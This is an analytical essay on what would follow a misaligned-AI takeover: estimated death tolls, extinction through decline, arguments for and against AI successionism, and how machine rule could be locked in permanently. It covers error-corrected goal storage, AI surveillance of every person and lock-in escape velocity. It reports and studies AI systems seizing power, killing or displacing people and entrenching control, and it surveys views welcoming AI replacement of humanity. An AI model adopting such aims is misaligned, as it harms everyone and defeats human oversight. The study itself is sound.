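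These examples give good reason to doubt that people kept by machines would live as they wished. They are weaker evidence for extinction, since in several of them people are still alive. Soares concedes that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid, but thinks this matters little compared with losing everything else people could have done with the universe. Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns the galaxies, so a warning that everyone will die ought to be accurate.

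In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects that about half of all people would die if misaligned AI systems seized power, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. Greenblatt attributes about 15 percentage points of that chance to industrial expansion, about 5 to killing during the takeover, and about 4 to machines that actively wanted people dead.

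The result depends mainly on Greenblatt's guess that there is an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. That motive could be kindness, or it could be that others who cared about humans, such as aliens the machines met later, might offer something in return for their survival. One reader who agreed with the form of the argument put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that figure is right and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning holds, extinction after a takeover is more likely than not. Nobody can measure this probability, so the 25 per cent is little more than a clear statement of one person's judgement.

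Christiano worries most that machines might be fighting each other. If people slowed one side down by a few days, it would matter little to machines as a whole, but that side could lose the war. A side that cared slightly about people might then sacrifice them, as human armies have sacrificed civilians they had nothing against. Weak machines would also be more dangerous to people than strong ones, because they might need threats or mass killing to win.

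### Machines with only one planet

Keeping people alive would take two parts in 10¹⁵ of the energy available to machines that already had the whole output of the Sun. But machines would begin with only the Earth, where farms cover about a third of the land. If people kept their farms, the machines would have to do without a large share of the best sites for solar panels, mines and factories. People living in shelters on artificial food would take up much less space, but somebody would have to build the shelters.

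Heat could become a problem before a shortage of land did. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If machines raised that by 30 per cent a year using nuclear power, after about 24 years they would be releasing roughly a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by well over 10 degrees. Machines that tolerated heat might not stop there. Christiano finds this kind of damage more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere.

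The argument that sparing humans would take few resources is therefore weakest for the first decades, when the machines would also be weakest and most likely to have rivals. They could avoid the damage by moving heavy industry into space early, and on Christiano's figures a patient civilisation would lose almost nothing by doing so. But machines that were impatient, or in a race, might not wait. Greenblatt also points out that people and organisations often neglect minor priorities that would take little effort because they never get round to them, and a machine civilisation might do the same.

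### Extinction without killing

Humanity could die out without anyone being killed if people stopped having enough children. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity could go extinct quickly, through rogue AI, or gradually. In the gradual case, people who could no longer afford food or housing, the condition of absolute disempowerment, might die younger and raise fewer children. People living in comfort might also have fewer children because they preferred other ways to spend their lives.

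Suppose each generation were half the size of the last, which is what happens when women have about one child each. South Korea's birth rate is already lower than that. With 29 years to a generation, the world's population would fall like this:

| Generations | Years | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 5 | 145 | 250 million |
| 10 | 290 | 7.8 million |
| 15 | 435 | 244,000 |
| 21 | about 610 | 3,800 |

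If each generation were half the size of the last, the population would fall below 5,000, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for extinction, after 21 generations, or about 600 years. If each generation were 80 per cent the size of the last, the same fall would take nearly 1,900 years. Greenblatt counts only deaths within 300 years of a takeover, so even the faster decline would not count as extinction in those estimates.

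People could reverse the decline through most of this time. At year 290, millions would still be alive, about as many as before farming. If women then had a little over four children each, the population would double every generation and return to 8 billion in about ten generations. Recovery would become much harder towards the end, because a few thousand people spread over several continents might not meet and might no longer have the doctors to keep mothers and infants alive.

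A uniform decline is also unlikely if people are free to live as they choose. Suppose that 1 per cent of humanity, 80 million people, belonged to communities that kept their numbers steady, perhaps for religious reasons. By the tenth generation they would outnumber everyone else ten to one, and the total would stop falling at around 80 million. Humanity would die out only if whatever lowered births affected those communities too. High food prices, a loss of land or rulers who controlled who had children could do that. People's preferences alone probably could not, unless machines had great influence over what everyone wanted.

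### A kept few, a slow decline or a sudden end

If machines cared slightly about humans, they might still keep very few of them, because preserving the species takes far fewer resources than keeping every person alive. Ten thousand people need about a megawatt of food energy, roughly what one large wind turbine supplies, while 8 billion need 800,000 times as much. Machines might therefore keep a small population and let everyone else die, which would not be extinction but would still mean the death of almost everyone now alive. The survivors would live in a habitat they had not designed, and would depend on the machines to maintain it and to decide how many children they could have.

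Neglect would more naturally lead to a slow decline. Machines would have no policy towards people, and food, land or medicine would gradually become harder to get. Some groups would adapt and others would disappear, so the population might fall for centuries without reaching zero. Each generation could grow up thinking its smaller population was normal. If people still had land and the means to farm it, the decline could end with a stable population of poor farmers. Extinction would become likely only if the machines kept expanding into the places where the last communities lived.

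For humans to die out quickly after losing control, several more things would have to go wrong at once. The machines would have to be able to run power stations, mines and chip factories without people. They would also have to aim to eliminate humans, or have so little regard for them that they would accept a war or an overheated planet. Even people in mountain valleys, on remote islands and in sealed bunkers would have to die. An AI that attacked while it still depended on human workers would probably destroy itself and much of civilisation, but leave some people alive.

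## Would a machine civilisation be humanity's end or its continuation?

People could agree on every fact about a future in which machines outlive all humans and still disagree about whether humanity would have ended. They would disagree partly about what the words mean and partly about what makes a successor count as ours.

### What the word "humanity" covers

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk concerned threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and he kept the phrase when he revised the definition ten years later, as Convergence Analysis notes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He deliberately avoided naming the human species. Our descendants might change so much, through evolution or technology, that they could no longer interbreed with people like us. Bostrom argued that this need not be a catastrophe, because the biological concept of a species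 may not match what we have reason to value.

Ord wants "humanity" to cover any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. A machine could therefore belong to humanity in his sense if we made it and it could weigh right and wrong.

Most people mean something narrower, *Homo sapiens* alone, according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*.

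If an AI killed everyone and then ran the planet by itself, humanity would be extinct on the narrow reading. Torres (2025) argues in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that humanity would not be extinct on Bostrom's reading, because the AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. On Ord's reading, it would depend on whether the AI could respond to moral reasons. Torres's point about Bostrom is correct but limited, because Bostrom also counts a lasting loss of potential as an existential catastrophe and could use that term for this future without calling it extinction.

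The narrow reading has an awkward result too. Palaeontologists call it *pseudoextinction* when a species disappears by evolving into another. According to *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), this will probably happen to us over long periods. Anyone who cared only about *Homo sapiens* would then have to say that humanity had died out, even though every generation had raised healthy children.

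Baum and colleagues call a civilisation human if it traces back to the people alive now, even if robots lead it. They sort its possible paths into four classes: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion into space. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. Their graphs plot the size of civilisation but don't specify how to measure it, because population might mean little in a civilisation led by something other than *Homo sapiens*. The line could therefore keep rising after the last human had died. This is a sensible way to study the far future, but it leaves open whether a machine civilisation would be a good replacement for us. The fourteen co-authors include Torres and the economist Robin Hanson, who have very different views on that.

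Torres offers more precise terms in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023):

- *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- *Final extinction* happens if our species disappears and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction* happens if we leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose an AI with the goal of making paperclips killed everyone for the atoms in their bodies. That would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would survive us. It would also be normative extinction by nearly anyone's standards. If people instead turned themselves into a new species and the last unmodified humans died of old age, that would be only terminal extinction.

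The distinction affects how to read public warnings. In May 2023 prominent AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Torres argues that some signatories would mind final or normative extinction but not terminal extinction. Torres is right that signatories may mean different things by "extinction", but one who defines humanity broadly need not want anyone to die.

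### People who would welcome a successor

Moravec called intelligent machines "the children of our minds". In *Mind Children*, he argued that people already pass on much of what matters to them through culture rather than genes. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, they could carry on that culture without us. Torres quotes him describing himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last ...".

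Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of *emulations*, computer models of particular human brains that think as their originals did. Firms copy the most productive ones in enormous numbers, while biological humans retire on their investments. In essays on AI, Hanson has argued that machines built from scratch would also be our descendants. People already accept that their biological descendants will have values they would find strange, so he sees much of the fear of AI as a fear of the future.

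Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says humanity's succession by AI is inevitable and we should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. If succession were inevitable, resisting it would be pointless, but we would still need another reason to call it good.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. About 100 guests came to his symposium on the idea in San Francisco, according to a June 2025 *Wired* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He held another in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, and Sigal Samuel reported from it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026).

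In New York, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of experience and moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though their attendance is not evidence of their employers' views. The guests also disagreed with one another. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution, with only a select group of people making the transition. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI that had learned from human writing.

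In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres thinks the label hides how many people hold a related view. Torres distinguishes people who want autonomous machines to take over from people who want to become digital beings themselves. Sam Altman seems closer to the second group, since in 2018 he signed up with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains for possible uploading. Some in the second group expect ordinary humans to live on alongside the new beings. Torres finds this implausible because humans would be useless and in the way. But sparing them would take so little effort that their uselessness alone does not settle what would happen to them.

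Public remarks on the subject are often ambiguous. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. But Musk did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

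### Why it might matter that the survivors are human

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who says we ought to judge our survival from the point of view of the universe. But it does not show that machine lives would be worthless, since a conscious machine would be someone too. Parents can put their own children first without thinking that other children don't matter, and humans could take the same attitude towards machines.

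Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, according to Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*. Because this dignity does not depend on intelligence or usefulness, a cleverer machine would have no better claim to it. People who reject the theology can still accept much of the conclusion. Laws against murder protect everyone equally, however intelligent they are. If greater ability entitled machines to replace us, it would be hard to explain why it does not entitle more gifted people to replace others.

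Some people care about self-government as well as survival. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI company in San Francisco who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo replies that even hopeful visions like this one leave people little room to determine their own future. On this view, an ideal machine government would be a loss even if every human stayed alive and happy. Chin and colleagues likewise see successionism as a proposal that humanity give up setting its own goals, though they note that Faggella explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying humans.

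*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay critical of successionism, attributes its appeal to the strain of building something that one fears might end the world. People under that strain look for a story that puts them on the right side of history. This explanation is plausible, but it does not refute the view, since a comforting belief can be true. It is a reason to give less weight to how many AI developers hold the view.

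Faggella's argument also gives no reason to hurry. In most of the growth scenarios that Baum and colleagues sketch, delaying technological transformation makes a civilisation permanently smaller, but the loss could be small. If the resources within reach dwindle over roughly 10 billion years, as Christiano assumes, spending a thousand years checking whether a successor was worthy would lose about a ten-millionth of them. An argument for hurrying would need another premise, such as a high risk that humans will destroy themselves first.

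### Testing continuity on four cases

People who call machines humanity's continuation usually appeal to descent, shared values, the consent of those replaced, consciousness or memory. These criteria give different answers in four cases: uploaded people, who are computer copies of individual human brains; merged people, who replace parts of their bodies and minds with machines over several generations; AIs trained on human culture, which resemble today's language models but run a civilisation by themselves; and unrelated optimisers, which pursue a goal that has nothing to do with people.

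| Case | Descent | Shared values | Consent of those replaced | Consciousness | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded people | Copies of individual humans, without their DNA | Yes, at first | From those who upload, but perhaps not from others | Disputed | Yes, of human lives |
| Merged people | Unbroken, and partly genetic | Yes, with gradual change | To each step, but perhaps never to the whole | Yes, at first | Yes |
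| AIs trained on human culture | Made and taught by humans | Partly | Perhaps none | Unknown | Human records, but no human past |
| Unrelated optimisers | Made by humans | No | No | Unknown | Human records, if useful |

Descent is a useful test only if we say what kind we mean. Under the definition Baum and colleagues use, all four cases count as human civilisation, including the optimisers, even if they killed their makers. If we require genetic descent, the uploaded people do not count, although they would remember their human childhoods.

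**Shared values**, as a criterion, would exclude the optimisers and include the uploaded people, at least at first. Hanson's argument makes this criterion hard to apply over long periods, because human values have changed a lot in a few centuries without anyone concluding that humanity had ended. How values change probably matters as much as how far they change. People gave up defending slavery after enslaved people and their allies argued and fought for the change, whereas a company that set an AI's values in training could change them within a month without persuading anyone.

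**Consent** concerns how the replacement happens, not what the successor is like. Of two identical machine civilisations, one could have inherited the Earth from people who chose to have no children, while the other could have killed the people it replaced. Consent is also hard to obtain. Under the New York biologist's plan, a few people would choose to merge and the rest would be left behind. If merging took six generations, each generation might agree to a small change without anyone agreeing to the final result, much as nobody chose modern English over Old English.

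**Consciousness** seems to many people to be necessary for a machine civilisation to count as humanity's continuation. Ord describes a world in which we replace ourselves with machines incapable of feeling as a disaster that people might choose by mistake. But consciousness cannot be sufficient, because machines that only make paperclips might be conscious too. A universe full of them, even if they were contented, would contain experiences but nothing else that we would recognise as ours.

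The case for continuity through memory is strongest for uploaded people. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that would replace a patient's brain with a simulation one layer at a time, while the patient pressed a button to compare the two. If the simulation passed every comparison, the uploaded person would remember choosing the operation. But if a scanner could copy the brain without harming it, the original person would still eventually die, and the copy's memories would be little comfort to them.

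*Eigenism* (2026) treats identity as a matter of degree, so a future person or AI can be partly the same as an earlier one. This suits the merged people, since nobody would have to identify the day they stopped being human. It also means the question of whether humanity has continued might have no yes-or-no answer.

The New York researcher's claim about the human spirit relies on memory in a weaker sense. An AI that had read every diary would know what the dead had written without remembering their lives, just as a historian of Rome does not remember living there. Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025) want AI missions to carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. This would preserve evidence of humanity, which is worth having, but a museum would also do that. *Eigenism* describes a closer tie, in which an AI shares so much history with people that losing them would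 mean losing part of itself. Such an AI would have strong reasons to keep humans alive, so the machines with the best claim to be our heirs might also be the least willing to replace us.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The facts about descent would be on record. Pollsters or governments could also easily find out whether people consented, if they asked beforehand and described the choice honestly, but a poll could not settle whether a 70 per cent majority has the right to decide for everybody.

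Memory can also be tested. An uploaded woman's husband could ask about things that only she knew, and friends could compare her decisions over several years with those she used to make. Researchers can test an AI's values by watching how it behaves when it could gain by acting badly. The results are less reliable if the AI can tell it is being tested, and they would be weak evidence of its values after it had redesigned itself many times.

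Consciousness is the hardest to test. An accurate emulation of a person would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce whatever that person would have said. A language model's statements are also poor evidence, because it learned to talk from conscious people. The most useful evidence would be a theory that correctly predicted, from brain activity alone, when people are conscious under anaesthesia or in sleep. Scientists could then check whether a computer had the features the theory relied on. They would still have to decide which of those features matter, and a theory based on living brains might be wrong about silicon.

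No experiment could show whether a copy's survival should matter to the original, whether our species deserves special loyalty, or whether being well governed makes up for not governing ourselves. People who knew everything about an uploaded civilisation could still disagree about all three.

### What each position would count as a loss

| What matters most | A future that would be a loss | A future that would be acceptable |
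|---|---|---|
| The survival of *Homo sapiens* | A flourishing civilisation of uploaded people, with no biological humans | Humans living much as they do now for as long as possible |
| The potential of humanity and its descendants (Bostrom and Ord) | Any permanent end to progress, even if humans survive | Conscious, moral successors that achieve great things |
| A worthy successor (Faggella) | Humans forever confining better minds to the role of tools | Such minds in charge, even if our species eventually disappears |
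| Human self-government (Teslo) | A kind AI ruling contented people forever | Humans deciding their own future, with AI as a tool |
| Avoiding suffering and early death (Torres) | Any future reached through mass killing | Humanity fading away because people freely chose to have no children |

On nearly all of these views, it would be a loss if the optimisers killed everyone, so the sharpest disputes are about futures that at least some people would choose. Someone who cares only about the species would be satisfied if humans lived forever much as they do now. Ord would call that future an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruled out anything better. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate a child, which causes no immediate suffering but may deprive the child of most of what life could have offered.

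Torres holds, with some qualifications, what they call an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. People who hold a *further-loss view* think that the absence of humans afterwards is also bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing wrong with everyone choosing not to have children. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted to maximise total happiness, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". People who hold a *pro-extinctionist view* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them reject killing as the means.

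For anyone who, like Sidgwick, judges outcomes by total happiness, the result can depend entirely on whether humanity includes digital people. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if our species lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and lives of 100 years. Writers who include digital people spread across the universe put the number at 10⁵⁸ or more, about 2 × 10⁴³ times as many. Digital people would dominate the expected total even if we gave only a one-in-a-trillion chance that they could be conscious. The calculation would therefore favour digital successors on almost any evidence about consciousness, which is a good reason to distrust it as a way of deciding whether to replace ourselves.

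## What could make replacement permanent?

People who disagree about whether machines could be worthy successors to humanity can still agree that a bad replacement is worse if it is permanent. But "permanent" may mean that nobody ever reverses the replacement, or that there was almost no chance of reversing it from the start.

### Permanent in hindsight and permanent in prospect

A replacement is permanent in hindsight if nobody ever reverses it. It is permanent in prospect, at a particular time, if the chance that anyone will reverse it from then on is negligible. Usually a replacement is both or neither, but there are exceptions. If machines took power, people had a good chance of regaining it in any decade, and an asteroid killed everyone sixty years later, the takeover would have been permanent in hindsight but not in prospect. A machine regime that looked certain to last would have been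 permanent in prospect on its first day, even if a freak accident destroyed it thirty years later.

Greaves faces the same choice in her survey of definitions of existential catastrophe. On the after-the-fact definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually costs humanity much of the value of its future, so even a kind act can qualify. If helping a stranger across the road changes who is born later, and one of those people founds a permanent tyranny, the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny.

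A before-the-fact definition counts an event as a catastrophe if it removes much of the future's expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that its subjects have about a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing. Under this definition the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, whereas under an after-the-fact definition it is a catastrophe only if the dictatorship is never overthrown, which has a probability of about 99 per cent. A stricter test would count only losses from which recovery is impossible, but Greaves points out that perhaps nothing would pass it, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back.

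Anyone judging in advance also has to decide whose probabilities to use. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Recovery is likely on the public's evidence, but the actual chances make it almost impossible. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe, and that discovering the lock-in years later would only be bad news. Humans could therefore pass the point of no return long before they had any evidence of it.

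Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She adds "permanent" to exclude cases such as a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The word can't mean "certain to last", because she also wants to count the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape.

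### How small the chance of reversal would have to be

Suppose the chance of reversal is the same every year, and call it p. The replacement has to survive each year in turn, so the chance that it is still in place after T years is

(1 − p)^T

If replacement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reversed each year, it has a 63 per cent chance of being reversed within a thousand years.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Time until reversal is as likely as not | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
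|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.34% | about 200 years | about 3% | effectively zero |
| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 50% | effectively zero |
| 0.00007% | about a million years | 99.9% | 50% |

The dictatorship Greaves describes would be even harder to dislodge. A 1 per cent chance of falling over a million years would mean a yearly chance of about one in 100 million. The yearly chance would be difficult to estimate for a real regime, but anyone claiming permanence would have to defend figures this small.

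### The record of human states

The second row of the table uses data from Ciliberti (2025). *On the Life Cycle of Empires* analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half of them ended within 210. Their lifetimes fit a yearly risk of ending of 0.34 per cent, whatever the empire's age. Arbesman (2011) had found the same pattern in 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average. A machine regime would need a yearly risk nearly 5,000 times lower than Ciliberti's figure to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

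Marten Scheffer and colleagues found a different pattern among young states. In 324 pre-modern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The team's paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, notes in its abstract that this levelling allowed a few states to last for millennia. But neither analysis found that states became safer as they aged, which would have to happen for a regime to become permanent.

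These figures depend on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024) warns in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an end in his data may be a total collapse, a change of constitution such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. He left out Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived empires on Ciliberti's list, because their statehood or dates were too uncertain.

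The Chinese case also shows that a form of rule can outlast the rulers. Few dynasties lasted more than 300 years, but emperors governed China from 221 BCE to 1912, and a farmer seldom gained any say in government when a dynasty fell. Similarly, the fall of one machine regime might only bring another to power. If machine regimes fell as often as human empires, but only one fall in ten returned power to people, p would be 0.034 per cent. The chance of reversal would then take about 2,000 years to reach 50 per cent.

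### Why machines might last longer

Every state in these records depended on people, who grow old, change their minds and sometimes rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this dependence. They think AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Such an institution would first have to preserve an understanding of its goal. Writing is not enough for this. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind that had learned their goals in detail, and the institution could run an unchanged copy whenever a hard case came up. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill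 compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Stored copies decay, but errors in one digital copy can be corrected by comparing it with others. Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the wrong digit at some position, and the system uses the majority value. It makes a mistake only if at least two copies are wrong at that position, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability is about one in 10¹⁷. The calculation holds only if the errors are independent, so an institution relying on this method would have to keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire could reach them all.

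Perfect storage doesn't stop a mind from changing as it learns. An AI that acts in the world has to take in new facts, and if its goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human goals seem to be, those facts could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a state the institution has already tested, and having fresher copies supervise any system whose work requires a long memory. Before a major decision, the institution could run many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and check that they agreed. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could shield them from it or, in the extreme, forbid philosophy and new technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI systems might have moral standing, in which case running them this way could itself be a moral catastrophe.

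Machines would also not need heirs. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, because without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four more years.

Finally, the institution would need enough power to suppress rivals. If most of the world's military and economic powers set it up together, its AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction, found a competing power or escape into space. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, monitoring each of 8 billion people around the clock with a separate AI would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the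 world's output. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of their range, the monitoring would cost about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

Natural disasters would rarely be a threat. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 a century. If this were the only risk, humans would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years. Machines could last longer, because most asteroids and supervolcanoes do the most harm by blocking out the sun for several years, and machines could run on nuclear power. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth, since an institution willing to halt all progress would face few surprises. They give at least a 20 per cent probability that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

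### Lasting power without a world government

MacAskill argues that the distribution of power could become permanent even if no single institution ruled the world. Two countries could build armies of AI systems loyal to a treaty between them. Rulers could choose the values of the next generation, human or artificial, so that nobody wished to rebel and surveillance became unnecessary.

Settling space could make the distribution of power permanent without anyone intending it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first reaches them or buys them at auction can keep them indefinitely, and everyone else would have little chance of getting a share later. MacAskill thinks space settlement might happen surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research, because launching small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's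 energy output.

A regime would not need all of these tools on its first day. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for 10 years, use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Because p falls over time, the simple formula no longer applies. Suppose the rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, which makes them more likely to fall in their first decade than a typical empire. They then have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving 17 periods, each twice as long as the one before, which add up to more than a million years. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, they have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

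MacAskill also counts a society as locked in if its rulers could give power back at any time but never will, because that can keep the society fixed just as well as if they had lost the ability to change it.

### Drift, rivals and aliens

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about one of MacAskill's books, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age either, but it still "rots", largely because other programs and machines change around it. An institution that froze its surroundings might avoid this problem, but it would stagnate.

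Tests on current AI give some support to both sides. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models ran a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker model that had drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. Resetting should help against this kind of drift, since it came from what the models had just read. But an institution that worked for centuries would have to pass records from one system to the next, and those records could cause later systems to drift too.

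Drift in machines' goals threatens the permanence of particular values more than the permanence of machine rule, because those goals could change many times without people regaining control. People would benefit only if the new goals included returning power to them, or if the machines came into conflict with one another.

Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that, of the sources of change in history, competition between societies seems the one technology is least likely to remove. It might still end if one power gained a lead of a few months that was equivalent to centuries of progress, or if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy. If competition continued, Karnofsky suggests, it might favour digital beings that do little except strive for resources. People would then lose their place for good, even though nobody had locked in that outcome.

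Rivalry among machines could also give people a chance to regain power if one side wanted their help, but helping the winning side might not protect them afterward. Indigenous allies helped the Spanish conquistadors destroy the Aztec empire, and Spain then ruled the region for three centuries.

Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so it could not last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues broadly agree about the timing. This is a good objection to the claim that machine rule could be eternal, but it offers people little comfort, because complex life on Earth has only one or two billion years left anyway, and aliens who defeated the machines would have no particular reason to restore human rule.

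### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build one they could not later change. They assume that engineers can give AI the intended goals, and they don't address whether machines that seized power against their makers' wishes could build anything as stable. Those machines might struggle, as their makers did, to make successors that share their goals.

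Karnofsky thinks lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can choose it in any year, while a locked-in society may never get out. If the chance were 1 per cent a century, lock-in would be more likely than not within 7,000 years. But the same reasoning applies to any condition that is easy to enter and hard to leave, including extinction and a constitution that keeps humans in charge for good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only democratic votes or moral reflection could change. The passage of time may therefore make some permanent condition likely without making machine rule more likely than human rule.

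### What people could rebuild

The value of p also depends on what people would still have. If machines had taken over their work and decisions, people would need to recover skills, institutions and bargaining power.

Lost skills are easiest to recover if someone else has kept them. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed quickly after an American fleet arrived in 1853 because foreigners had gone on making guns. If no living person had performed surgery, the only practised teachers might be machines. But if books and recordings survived, determined students could probably relearn much of surgery within a generation or two.

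Whole populations have also recovered from disasters, though none of those described here had to compete with machines for their land. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* reports that downturns left survivors more resilient, perhaps because they learned more about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. But recovery can become harder when crises repeat. The Pueblo farmers of the American south-west went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

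Institutions are harder to rebuild than skills, because a constitution works only if people are used to obeying it. Poland regained independence in 1918 after 123 years of foreign rule. Its people had kept their language and a strong sense of nationhood, but they also had to wait for war and revolution to break all three empires that had divided the country. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will lose the ability to plan for the long term within decades, and that AI systems will go on applying the values of 2026 after people's values have changed. The prediction is speculative, and the outcome would not require anyone to intend it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an AI process can keep going because an institution depends on it, even when no single copy of the model runs continuously.

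Relearning lost skills would not by itself restore people's bargaining power, because a surgeon who relearned the trade would gain no leverage over machines that operated better and more cheaply. A society that still controls the machines can reverse economic displacement fairly easily by restricting them, and people who have lost control can regain it more easily if the economy still needs their work. People who had lost both control and their economic role would have to rely on force, conflict among the machines, or the machines' goodwill.

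### Extinction

However poor those prospects were, p would stay above zero while people were alive, because somebody could still try. After extinction, *Homo sapiens* could return only if someone else had kept human genomes and the means to turn them into children and raise them.

If machine successors had kept the means to bring humans back, p would be the yearly chance that they decided to do it. That chance might be very low, but with good error correction they could do it as easily after a million years as after ten. If nobody had kept the means, p would be practically zero. This is the only kind of replacement that is plainly irreversible. Calling any other kind permanent means judging that living people, or machines able to restore humans, will never try to reverse it or never succeed.

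MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Human extinction may therefore be less final for someone who cares about civilisation in general, but a new intelligent species would not bring back *Homo sapiens*.

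## What observations would show that replacement is permanent?

Observers must infer whether a replacement is permanent from what machines do, how long the replacement has lasted and what happens when people try to change it, because they cannot observe the yearly chance that people will reverse it.

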